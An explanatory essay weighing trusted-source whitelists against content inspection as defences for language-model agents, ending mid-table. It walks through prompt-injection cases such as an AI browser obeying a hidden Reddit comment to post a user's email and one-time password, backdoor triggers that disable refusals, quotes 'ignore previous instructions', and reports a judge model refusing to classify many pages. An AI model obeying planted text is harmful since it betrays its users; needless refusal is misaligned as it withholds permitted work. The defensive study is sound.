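# Restricting What AI Models Read: Trusted Sources versus Content Inspection

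## Two ways to decide what a model may read

A large language model is a program that learns from a vast amount of text and then writes text in response to input from users and their software. Strangers wrote most of what it reads, and some of them write to corrupt or mislead it. Developers can restrict what a model reads in two main ways. A *source whitelist* is a list of approved sources; the system rejects text from anywhere else by default. *Content inspection* means analysing the text itself to decide whether to admit it, whoever sent it. The choice has become more urgent with *agents*, systems in which a model browses the web, operates other software and acts for its user, because a misleading sentence can cause an agent to buy something or leak a password.

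### A stranger's comment

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two robot vacuum cleaners. The agent searches the web and opens a thread on Reddit, where anyone can register and post. Most of the comments come from people who own one of the machines, but another commenter has added a line telling AI systems to drop the comparison, recommend the second machine, and warn the user that the first one overheats.

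*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this attack on software that summarises product reviews. In July 2025 the browser company Brave found that a more serious version worked against a released product, its competitor Perplexity's AI browser Comet, which obeyed instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. The user only had to ask for a summary of the page. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* reports that Comet then looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login password, read it in the user's open Gmail account and posted both the address and the password as a reply to the comment. Perplexity issued fixes, which Brave later found incomplete.

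Comments of this kind are still a small part of what people plant on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrasings of instructions to AI systems and confirmed 12,075 instructions. Of these, 220 were in users' comments and posts, and site operators had placed about four in five. A search for known phrasings misses new ones, so the true numbers are probably higher.

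A whitelist that includes Reddit admits the whole vacuum cleaner thread, including the planted line. Leaving Reddit off the list keeps that line out but also removes every owner's experience, and without reviews a shopping agent cannot reliably judge the quality of what it finds, as *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) notes. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, measured part of the loss by blocking eight user-written sites for Co-STORM, an agent that writes reports with citations. It retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and ran no extra searches to make up the difference. Automated quality scores fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though Zhang and colleagues warn that such scores mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes. Their test used a blocklist, which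 refuses named sites and admits the rest; a whitelist that omitted the same sites would lose at least as much. A whitelist could also name accounts instead of sites, but hardly any commenter would be on it.

Content inspection can check the comments one at a time, dropping the stranger's and keeping the others, but its success depends on the detector. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy et al., 2026) tested two current detectors on review pages for travel services. One flagged 46% of the planted instructions and none of the genuine reviews. The other flagged 84% of the planted instructions but also 8% of the genuine reviews. False reviews that contain no instructions are more likely to get through, and most do.

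### The two rules and their combinations

The whitelist rule admits a text *x* if its source *s* belongs to *W*, the set of approved sources. The inspection rule admits *x* if *f*(*x*) < *t*, where *f* is a detector that scores how harmful a text looks and *t* is a threshold the operator chooses. Only the inspection rule uses the content of *x*, and it does not use *s*.

Either rule can mistakenly admit harmful text or refuse useful text. (A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags.) An operator who has both rules can join them with "and", so that a text must satisfy both, or with "or", so that one is enough. Joining them with "and" admits no more harmful text than either rule would alone, but refuses at least as much useful text. Joining them with "or" has the opposite effect on both errors.

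The second detector that Zendel and colleagues tested let through 16% of the planted instructions and refused 8% of the genuine reviews. To illustrate the trade-off, we can pair it with an invented whitelist that admits 10% of harmful text and refuses 40% of useful text, assuming that the two make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Harmful text admitted | Useful text refused |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelist alone | 10% | 40% |
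| Detector alone | 16% | 8% |
| Whitelist and detector | 1.6% | 44.8% |
| Whitelist or detector | 24.4% | 3.2% |

Assuming independence is optimistic, because attackers choose where to post. If Reddit is on the whitelist and the attacker posts there, the whitelist stops none of the attacker's text. The "or" rule then admits all of that text. The "and" rule admits 16% of it, the same share as the detector alone, and still rejects nearly half of the useful text.

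Both combinations are special cases of a rule with a separate threshold for each source: admit *x* if *f*(*x*) < *t*(*s*). With "or", the threshold for approved sources is so high that everything passes, and other sources get the ordinary threshold. With "and", approved sources get the ordinary threshold, and the threshold for other sources is so low that nothing passes. An operator can also choose intermediate thresholds, for instance to screen a stranger's post more strictly than a manufacturer's manual. Sorting by source also saves money by reducing the number of model calls. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening every retrieved page with a language model would add 33–61% to the number of model calls their three test agents make, compared with 7–11% for screening only the user-written pages.

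### Authentic, intact, true, harmless to read

A whitelist works only if the system knows where a text really came from. Anyone can type a famous name at the top of a message, but cryptography provides a way to check the source. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, its *hash*, and changing a single letter of the file gives a different hash. A sender also has two long numbers called *keys*: a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a document, the sender computes its hash and transforms that hash with the private key to produce a *signature*. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the public key to test whether it matches the signature. A match means that someone with the private key signed exactly this text.

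The recipient still has to learn whose key it is. A *certificate* is a signed statement that binds a key to a name or a permission, and a *certificate authority* is an organisation that checks people's identities before issuing them certificates. *Understanding Digital Signatures*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compares certificates to driving licences. It adds that a signature's security depends almost entirely on how well the owner guards the private key, because a thief who copies the key can sign as the owner.

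People often assume that signatures prove more than they do. A text is *authentic* if it came from the sender it names, and *intact* if nobody has altered it since. It is *true* if its claims are correct, and *harmless to read* if reading it will not turn the model against the people it works for. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a short guide for people who build AI systems, lists signatures, hashes and certificates alongside content analysis, although content analysis tests different properties from the other three.

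| Property | Can a whitelist check it directly? | Can content inspection check it directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | Yes, with a signature or another test of the sender | No |
| Intact | Yes, with a signature or a hash from a reliable place | No |
| True | No, only by inference from the source's record | No, it takes evidence from outside the text |
| Harmless to read | No, only by inference from the source's record | Yes, as an estimate |

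Organisations that run signing schemes acknowledge that their checks do not establish whether a record is true. One of them, the coalition C2PA, sets a standard for signed records of *provenance* (where a piece of data came from and who has handled it since). Under this standard, a valid record is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a trust list (C2PA, 2025).

A text can have some of the four properties and lack others. Google's AI Overviews once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. The joke was authentic and intact, and it contained no instructions for a machine, but it was bad advice. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) lists among the dangers to agents an attacker who takes over a service the agent relies on, such as an email account. Messages from that account pass every test of the sender but may still contain hostile instructions.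 Conversely, an anonymous post by a satisfied owner can be true and harmless, but a strict whitelist will reject it.

Harmlessness is the hardest of the four to judge, because it depends on the context and on which model reads the text. Khodayari and colleagues found 31,206 matches for suspicious phrasings in their data, and about half (15,387) were instructions to AI systems. The others included harmless quotations of the same words in tutorials, documentation and news articles about the attack. The researchers also tested planted instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The same text may therefore harm one system but not another, so a detector's score can at best estimate the risk to the system it protects.

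### Two occasions of reading and three harms

A model reads text during *training* and at *run time*. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous collection of text well. At run time, the finished model works on a user's request and any pages, emails and files that the surrounding software fetches. A bad text in training can affect everyone who uses the model, while a bad text at run time usually spoils only one task, unless the model saves it to a memory that it consults later.

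*Prompt injection* is text that a third party places in a model's input to make the model follow that party's instructions. The model receives this text at run time, and the Reddit comments above are examples. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct prompt injection" when the user types the hostile instructions.

*Data poisoning* is planting data in a training set to change how the trained model behaves. The attacker may want to create a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a particular trigger is present. In NIST's example, the trigger is a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Attackers have many opportunities because developers gather training text from many places, and NIST notes that poisoning a relatively small portion of the data can be enough. Publishers of training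 sets often supply a list of web addresses instead of the text itself, so an attacker can buy some of those domains and replace the pages. A simple list of addresses doesn't prevent this, because the addresses stay the same when the domains change owners. If the publisher also supplied a hash for each page, the downloader can detect the replacement because the new page gives a different hash. However, the downloader can't use the hash to detect a page that was already bad when the publisher recorded it.

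*False information* works without an instruction or a trigger, and it can reach a model on either occasion. Zhang and colleagues added one sentence recommending a made-up Mexican restaurant to a search result for a Reddit thread about restaurants in Austin, Texas. Co-STORM's report then described the restaurant as "highly recommended". They altered the results on their own machines and posted nothing on the real site. Across three agents and a range of topics, adding about 13 words to a single page got the attacker's chosen name into 38–51% of the reports for which the agent had received that page.

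Zhang and colleagues tried to detect the planted sentences with three statistical tests for unnatural-looking text, but none scored above 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The planted sentences read slightly more smoothly than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter against odd text would have removed the genuine comments first.

### One stream of tokens

A person who finds an order in a Reddit comment can see that a stranger wrote it, but a language model cannot see who wrote what in the same way. Before the model runs, the surrounding software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the fetched pages into one long text. It then cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a number. The model uses the whole sequence to compute which token is likely to come next, adds a token to the end, and repeats. The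 software inserts markers to show where the user's turn begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and an attacker can write imitations of them into a web page, as Bhattarai and Vu point out in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026).

Older technologies had the same weakness and got rid of it. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how AT&T ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Similarly, a website visitor could type a command into a form and the database would run it, so programmers now send the command and the visitor's entry separately. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will be fixed as completely.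 David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a database treats commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. A job applicant can therefore hide a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's model to approve it. Developers train models to give less weight to instructions in fetched text, which makes an attack less likely, but David C would rather put the effort into limiting what a misled model can do.

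Bhattarai and Vu state this point as a theorem. If a system separates commands from data by content alone, then some text that an attacker could write has a nonzero probability of passing for a command. Their proof is only a sketch, but the reasoning is simple. The attacker and the classifier both work with text, so the attacker can in principle produce any pattern that the classifier treats as trusted. The theorem rules out a guarantee that content inspection will stop every attack, even if the detector is itself a language model reading the same stream. It doesn't show how often attacks succeed, so it is compatible with the low compliance rates that Khodayari and colleagues measured.

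Ordinary software outside the model therefore has to do any firm check of provenance, before the texts are combined. That software can record which address it contacted and verify the certificate, and nothing a commenter writes will change the result. In the vacuum cleaner case, it can establish that the page came from Reddit and arrived intact, but the check provides no information about whoever wrote the comment.

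## The case for admitting only trusted sources

Supporters of whitelists want the operator to choose acceptable sources in advance and refuse everything else, because software can verify where a text came from but can't guarantee that it is harmless.

### Refusing by default

The same reasoning appears in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, which the paper credits to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", so that nobody gets in unless a rule lets them in. The main argument is that mistakes are easier to notice under this approach. An error in a rule that grants access tends to keep out someone the system should have admitted, and that person soon complains. An error in a rule that blocks access lets in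 someone the system should have refused, and in normal use nobody may notice.

Marcus Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) makes the case more bluntly. Ranum, who wrote firewall software in the 1990s, ranks "Default Permit" as the dumbest idea and "Enumerating Badness", or listing everything harmful, as the second. The antivirus packages of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and hundreds of new threats appeared every month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs. A list of those 30 is much easier to keep, and allowing only the programs on it also stops viruses that nobody has written yet. A client with a banking website once wanted to divert requests that matched known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to divert every request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses instead. He reports that this held up well but gives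 no figures.

The argument from mistakes is weaker for an agent that reads the web. Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about people and programs that ask for access, and a person wrongly refused has a reason to complain. A wrongly blocked web page sends no such complaint. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites, Co-STORM wrote its reports from fewer pages, and a user would have had no easy way to tell what was missing.

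### Wording, cost and accountability

A detector has to handle every way of phrasing an attack. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, give the example of an agent that finds a line in a company document asking it to check the system by locating login credentials. The same wording could be a routine maintenance step or an attempted theft. If a filter blocks "steal credentials", the attacker can ask for "authentication files" for a security audit instead. Rewording takes almost no effort, and an attacker can keep trying until something passes. But rewording doesn't help an attacker forge a signature, which requires the private key or a way to break the mathematics behind it.

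Source checks also take little compute. An ordinary computer can compare a name with a list or verify a signature in well under a millisecond, with no extra model calls. The operator can test the rule before using it and explain any refusal. Rewording a text doesn't change the result of a source check, but it can move a detector's score across the threshold, even if the detector is a fixed classifier that always gives identical text the same score.

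The remaining argument is that an operator can hold a known source accountable after an attack. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word *principal* for whoever receives permissions in a computer system, and describe the principal as "the unit of accountability". If a named supplier sends poisoned data, the operator can revoke the supplier's permission, find everything else the supplier sent, and perhaps go to court. An anonymous commenter whose comment fails a content check can post another.

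Revocation only deters people who can't easily get a new identity. If anyone can register an account in a minute, removing one achieves little. Revocation also doesn't undo past harm, because a model keeps what it learned in training, and an agent may have saved the supplier's text to its memory. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar problem in 1975, warning that a system that stores the results of earlier permission checks has to update them when permissions change.

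### What Schneier and the security agencies recommend

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier has argued for some of these measures. In *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025) classify prompt injection as a failure of *input integrity*, the quality and authenticity of the data entering a system. They put the Boeing 737 MAX in the same class, because faulty sensor data made its flight-control software repeatedly push the nose down. To protect input integrity, they recommend authenticating data sources, signing sensor data and checking diverse input channels against each other.

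Diverse channels can expose errors that authentication and signing miss. A broken sensor can send a wrong reading with a valid signature, but a working sensor beside it will give a different reading. In the vacuum cleaner case, the agent could check the claim about overheating against a regulator's recall notices and an independent laboratory's tests. This works only if the channels are independent, so ten websites that copied the same Reddit comment count as one channel.

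In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, Schneier and Raghavan (2025) complain that agents' observations lack authentication and integrity. But they also hold that agents must read untrusted sources to be useful, and they do not conclude that agents should read only approved ones. They doubt that cryptography can solve the problem, asking "How do you sign semantics?" A signature covers a string of bytes, while the danger lies in how a model will interpret them.

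Government agencies have come closer to recommending a whitelist. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to use data only from authoritative sources "to the extent possible". They recommend signing the original dataset and having anyone who later changes it sign the change. They also recommend recording where the data came from and what happened to it in a signed ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Under their advice, organisations should check hashes to detect tampering in storage or transit. Before a training run, they should also verify the certificate of the database holding the data and abort the run if the check fails.

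Besides relying on provenance, the agencies recommend searching training data for anomalies and asking suppliers to certify that their data is free of *known* compromised material. A supplier could honestly certify data containing poison that nobody has found. Most of this advice concerns datasets, but CISA (2026) has since announced separate joint guidance on adopting agents.

### From a domain name to the exact bytes

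Operators can mean several things by a "trusted source", and some are much harder to defeat than others. The table lists the checks from weakest to strongest.

| What the operator approves | What an attacker must obtain | Legitimate change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A domain name | The ability to post on the site, control of its server, or the domain itself | The site moves to another domain |
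| An account or publisher | The account's login, or control of the platform | A new maintainer publishes from a different account |
| A signature on a document | The private key, or a way to slip text in before signing | The author edits without signing again, or replaces the key |
| The exact bytes, by hash | Access to the file before approval, or to the list of hashes | Any change at all, even a corrected comma |

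Software checks a domain name by verifying the website's certificate, which shows that the software has reached that domain but not that the owner is honest. An attacker needs only a free account to post on Reddit. If a site doesn't let visitors post, the attacker can break in, or buy the domain if the owner lets it lapse. According to the NSA and its partners, an attacker can spend as little as $60 to buy enough expired domains to poison one large public dataset.

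Approving individual accounts solves the problem of strangers' comments, because a stranger can't post under an approved name without stealing the login or compromising the platform. But many platforms let anyone become a publisher, and if the list accepts every publisher on such a platform, an attacker can get on the list by becoming one.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested this with agents that had to choose a software package from a public catalogue. The attacker published a package from a genuine account and added one false sentence to its description, saying that development of a rival package had stopped and that this one was its successor. The sentence contained no instruction. In one pair, the agent installed the attacker's package even though the rival had 69 times as many weekly downloads and its latest release was fourteen months newer. The attack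 succeeded in all 72 pairs in the main test. Across 13 other agents, it succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, but some agents were never fooled and others were fooled almost every time.

Signing the attacker's description hardly helped. The attack still succeeded in 69 of the 72 pairs, and in half of its replies the model cited the valid signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only that the publisher endorsed the package, which was not in question.

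A signature does have advantages over an account. It travels with the document, so the document can move to another site, and someone who breaks into that site can't alter it unnoticed. The attacker has to steal the key or tamper with the text before the author signs it. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers broke into the company's software packaging process and inserted malicious code, and SolarWinds then signed the result as usual. Schneier and Ottenheimer report that the code reached 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and went undetected for 14 months.

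Signatures also cause trouble for systems that prepare text for a model. These systems often strip out menus, convert PDFs to plain text or cut long documents into pieces. Each step changes the bytes, so the signature no longer matches. The software therefore has to verify the original first, and the operator has to trust every program that handles the text afterwards.

*Pinning* a hash means recording the hash of one approved version and refusing anything else, so even the publisher can't substitute a different file. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function that produces 256 bits, an attacker trying random files would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to match a given hash, far more than any computer could make. Pinning suits a manual, a finished dataset or the description of a tool, but it is useless for prices or news. Somebody also has to decide that the file is good before pinning it. If that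 person reads the file first, then pinning, the strictest source check, records the result of an earlier content inspection. If they approve it without reading it, the system may keep accepting a bad file.

### Authenticated prompts and authenticated context

The checks so far apply to text from outside. An agent also acts on text it writes itself when it breaks the user's request into smaller instructions, sends them to tools and records the results. Rajagopalan and Rao protect the instructions with signatures (*authenticated prompts*) and the record with a chain of hashes (*authenticated context*). *A2AS* (2025) describes a lighter version in which software computes a hash for each prompt from its origin, content and metadata, and can reject a prompt whose hash no longer matches.

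Suppose a user asks an agent to analyse quarterly sales, and one of the reports contains a planted instruction to open a file called credentials.txt. Rajagopalan and Rao's system would handle this as follows.

1. The agent's software signs the user's request together with a policy. The policy has a list *A* of resources the agent may use, a list *D* of resources it may not use, and a set *C* of conditions such as "read only". Here *A* contains the sales folder and *D* covers any file with "credential" in its name.
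2. The agent derives a narrower instruction, such as searching the fourth-quarter report for revenue. The new prompt includes the text, identifier and signature of its parent, and the same three items from the original request. The agent then signs the new prompt.
3. The software works out the new prompt's policy by combining the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation. A resource is allowed only if all three allow it, and forbidden if any of them forbids it:

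   *A*(child) = *A*(parent) ∩ *A*(tool) ∩ *A*(organisation)

   *D*(child) = *D*(parent) ∪ *D*(tool) ∪ *D*(organisation)

For the conditions in *C*, the strictest version applies. The agent reads the planted line, follows it and asks a tool to open credentials.txt. A checkpoint in front of the tool looks up the agent's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and recomputes the policy. It refuses the request because the file is in *D*. Under default deny, it would also refuse any file missing from *A*.

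Authenticated context protects the agent's record of what has happened. After each tool call, the software computes a new hash from the old one:

*H*(new) = SHA-256(*H*(old) ‖ *s* ‖ *r*)

Here *s* is the signature on the request, *r* is the result that the tool returned, and ‖ means joining end to end. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so if someone later inserts "the user is an administrator" into the history, the recomputed hashes no longer match and the software detects the change. The record also has a counter that rises with every call, so an attacker can't resend an old signed request. Each record belongs to one user or agent, and the system rejects updates from anyone else.

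Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about the policies. The first is that a derived prompt permits only actions that all its ancestors permit. The second is that a resource forbidden at one step stays forbidden at every later step. The third is that no chain of prompts can exceed a fixed length, because the checkpoint rejects longer ones. The fourth applies the second to the original request and says that no descendant can reach a resource the request forbids. The proofs take only a few lines, since intersecting a list with others never adds to it and taking a union never removes anything from it.

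The guarantees depend on several assumptions. The attacker must be unable to break the signatures and hashes or tamper with the registry of agents, and the company that supplies the model must return its outputs unmodified. Every tool call must also go through a checkpoint. Finally, the policy must be correct, and Rajagopalan and Rao call writing policies the biggest limitation of their approach.

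In the sales example, the signature did not stop the attack, because the misled agent signed the request for credentials.txt with its own valid key. Only the policy blocked it. If the planted line had told the agent to leave a bad quarter out of its summary, the request would have broken no rule and every cryptographic check would have passed. The hash chain would have recorded the poisoned report as the result of an authorised call. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that these checks do not verify intent or prevent the misuse of legitimate permissions. For such cases they add an optional form of content inspection, a model that scores how far each instruction has drifted from the original request.

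They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and an overhead of 1.8%. This is weak evidence, because they describe only representative attacks and defer the full evaluation to later appendices. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, whose platform they built the system on. The theorems don't depend on those results, but they limit only what an agent can do after reading a hostile document, not which documents it reads.

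### Who writes the list?

Critics object that with a whitelist, someone still has to judge what is harmful. Whoever writes the list must make that judgement about whole sources, before seeing the texts. This is hardest on good new sources. A new review site has no track record, and it has less chance to build one while agents refuse to read it.

Ranum heard a version of this objection from IT executives, who said they couldn't list every program their companies relied on. He asked how they could call themselves chief technology officers if they had no idea what their technology was doing. That reply is fair for a company's own computers, where someone chose and installed each program, but it is less convincing for the web. A user who asks for advice on vacuum cleaners wants the agent to find useful pages that neither of them knew about.

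The security agencies are also sceptical about training data that developers collect by crawling the web. They call decisions about which domains to trust "ad-hoc and insufficient" and suggest looking for agreement between sources instead. For example, a developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet crawled data properly not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

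Supporters can reply that an operator can keep different lists for different uses. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, permissions depend on the task. A reservations clerk may book seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, but only the boarding agent may print the full passenger list. In the same way, a shopping agent could read any site for opinions about noise and battery life, take prices and safety notices only from retailers, manufacturers and regulators, and accept instructions to pay only from its user. A new review site could then start as a source of opinions only and be trusted for more as it builds a record.

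Louck and colleagues go further by dividing trust by subject. A publisher has *standing* to describe its own package but not a rival's. The catalogue already records who owns each package, so software can check standing without judging whether a claim is true. When they used this check to choose which descriptions to alter, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest selections. However, it doesn't catch a publisher who lies about its own package, and it would flag a true warning that a rival's package is no longer safe. The software must also work out from the prose which package each sentence is about, so even this source rule needs some analysis of the content.

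Tiers also don't keep sources separate once the agent starts work. If the operator admits a comment only as an opinion about noise, the comment still enters the same stream of tokens as the user's payment instructions, so separate software has to stop it from affecting the payment.

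## The case for inspecting the content itself

Supporters of content inspection want software to examine every text before a model reads it, because a planted instruction can mislead the model just as well from a newspaper's hijacked website as from a stranger's comment.

### Hostile text from approved places

Much hostile text arrives through services that most operators would whitelist. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 38,675 web pages containing attacks, most of them built around an instruction that Perplexity's browsing agent had encountered on a live website. In 57% of the pages, the instruction is in a user's post, a shared document or an email or other message. (The researchers moved some instructions when they rebuilt the pages, so the share is approximate.) Shared documents and messages alone account for 31% of the pages, and an agent has to read its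 user's mail and documents to be much use as an assistant. Khodayari and colleagues found a much smaller share in users' posts, but they searched public pages, which leave out most of what people read after logging in.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites forward visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can sometimes route an agent through a trusted domain to a hostile one. It adds that the internet is large, and that strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. These are arguments against whitelists more than for inspection. To guard against leaks of private data through web addresses, OpenAI checks whether the exact address already appears in an independent index of public pages.

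The strongest argument for inspection is that it lets an agent read pages nobody has assessed yet. A whitelist blocks all of these pages, whereas an inspector blocks only those it classifies as harmful. The best detector that Chen and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages in their original web format. At that rate, an agent could use about 987 of every 1,000 harmless pages from sites its operator had never heard of.

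### Pattern rules and hidden text

The simplest inspector searches for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues built a list of 3,963 phrases by collecting attack wordings such as "ignore previous instructions" and swapping in synonyms. They used an algorithm that looks for all the phrases in a single pass, which made it practical to search more than a billion pages. Rules are also quick to update. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains that Google can block a newly discovered attack with a configuration change, while its trained detectors need new examples and another round of training.

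A phrase rule misses any wording that isn't on its list, and it can't distinguish an order from a quotation. *Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) reports that, in a test of a small prototype, keyword filtering detected 52% of attacks, compared with 94% for a combination of classifiers, source records and checks on the model's output. Khodayari and colleagues found the instructions in their data by searching for known phrases, so their finding that 54 templates accounted for 95% of those instructions doesn't show that a short list of rules would be enough. The data would look repetitive even if many attackers wrote something original.

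Another kind of rule removes text that people can't see. A web page's code can contain comments and labels that browsers never display, and an author can write in white on white, shrink the letters to one pixel or put a picture on top of them. An inspector can load the page in a browser, work out what a visitor would see and delete the rest. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 87% of the instructions were invisible to visitors. The inspector has to do this before other software converts the page to plain text, because the conversion discards the evidence that a line was hidden. Loading every page takes longer than searching for phrases, and some hidden text is useful, such as the picture descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. The method also misses instructions that visitors can see, such as those in an ordinary comment posted on the page.

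### Trained classifiers

A developer trains a classifier by collecting passages labelled hostile or harmless and adjusting a model until it gives the hostile ones higher scores. The classifier can use any regularity that separates the two groups, including accidental ones. If most of the hostile examples came from forums and most of the harmless ones from newspapers, it might learn to recognise forums. *InjecGuard* (2024) found a similar shortcut in detectors that treated words such as "ignore" as signs of an attack. Two advanced detectors flagged a harmless sentence because it contained that word.

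Chen and colleagues tried to prevent such shortcuts by training on pairs of pages. Each attacked page *x*⁺ has a clean copy *x*⁻ that differs only in lacking the planted instruction. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

½[BCE(*f*(*x*⁺), 1) + BCE(*f*(*x*⁻), 0)] + *λ* · softplus(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻))

Here *f* is the detector's score. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty for wrong verdicts that grows with the detector's confidence in them. The function softplus(*z*) = ln(1 + *e*ᶻ) is close to zero when *z* is far below zero and close to *z* when *z* is large. The last term penalises the detector unless the attacked page outscores its clean copy by a comfortable margin, set by *m*. The weight of this penalty is *λ*. Recognising forums doesn't reduce the last term, because both pages in a pair come from the same forum.

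The resulting detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, is a small language model with 0.8 billion adjustable numbers. Chen and colleagues tested it on 18,350 pages, half of them attacked. Based on their accuracy figures, it caught about 98% of the attacked pages in the original web format. On pages converted to Markdown, a simplified text format, it caught about 94%, and its false positive rate rose from 1.35% to 7.40%. Running it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented processor. The test conditions favoured the detector because the training and test pages came from the same collection and nobody had rewritten the attacks to get past it.

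### A second model as judge

An operator can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a page contains an attack. The model needs no special training, and it can interpret sentences in context. For instance, it could recognise that a tutorial is quoting an attack to explain it.

In practice, the judges that Chen and colleagues tested often got this wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the attacked pages in web format but also flagged 14% of the clean ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% of the clean pages but caught about 80% of the attacked ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge at least a quarter of the pages. The leading models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages, roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much as the small classifier. A judge is also a language model reading untrusted text, so an attacker can address instructions to it.

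Running the check separately is still useful, even when the same model does both the check and the task. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models tasks on the attacked pages and, in separate runs, asked the same models to classify those pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it flagged the page as an attack when asked to classify it. A separate check could have stopped those attacks before the model started the task.

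### Checking a claim against other evidence

Phrase rules, classifiers and judges can work from the page alone, but an inspector that looks for false claims has to pick out a claim, search elsewhere for evidence that doesn't depend on the claim's author, and compare the two. Louck and colleagues' attacker claimed that work on a rival package had stopped, and in at least one case software could have cast serious doubt on this by comparing release dates. Researchers who study connected vehicles have proposed similar checks on what cars report to each other.

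Such checks can take many searches, because one product review may contain ten claims that each need their own. Some claims have no independent evidence. If an owner writes that a vacuum cleaner overheated last Tuesday, nobody else may know whether it did. An attacker can also plant supporting evidence along with the lie. Dehghantanha notes that a few planted documents can steer the answers of systems that look things up before replying. To resist this, the checker has to decide which evidence to believe, and that usually means judging sources.

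### Instructions, dangerous subjects and falsehoods

Content inspectors look for at least three things. In the thread about robot vacuum cleaners, one comment might order AI systems to recommend the second machine. Another might explain how to disable the safety circuit in its battery. A third might falsely say that the first machine overheats. An inspector could catch any one of these comments and miss the other two.

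A detector can look for instructions in the text, but plenty of harmless text contains them too. Button labels and help pages tell readers what to do. Some instructions to AI systems are also harmless. When Google searched a large public archive of web pages for planted instructions, it found site owners asking AI systems to add relevant context to their summaries, and it classed these requests as benign. Khodayari and colleagues counted 4,093 instructions meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, such as requests not to train on a page. A useful detector has to determine whether an instruction would make the agent act against its user, which is harder than detecting that the text addresses an AI.

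Some detectors look for dangerous subjects, such as weapons or self-harm. Recognising the subject is often easy, but deciding whether the text is harmful can be difficult, because a poisons hotline worker and a poisoner may read the same page. These detectors can also react to single words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several of them on harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks. Granite's false positive rate rose from 1.8% with one such word to 10.6% with three. LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma raised no false alarms, so this mistake is avoidable. However, a low false positive rate means little if the detector misses most attacks. In Chen and colleagues' test, Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B flagged only 1.4% of the clean pages in web format but caught only about 11% of the attacked ones.

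False statements are the hardest content for a detector to catch. A false sentence about one machine overheating can have exactly the same words as a true sentence about another, so no amount of training on wording will reliably separate them. Even if a detector catches 98% of planted instructions, that figure doesn't measure how well it catches false statements.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

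A detector that does well in tests can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an operator screens 10,000 pages, one of them malicious, with a detector that catches 95% of malicious pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise 0.95 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be correct.

In general, if *p* is the share of pages that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *q* the false positive rate, then

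share of alarms that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

The table gives the results for the same detector when malicious pages are more common.

| Malicious pages | Correct alarms per 10,000 pages | False alarms per 10,000 pages | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
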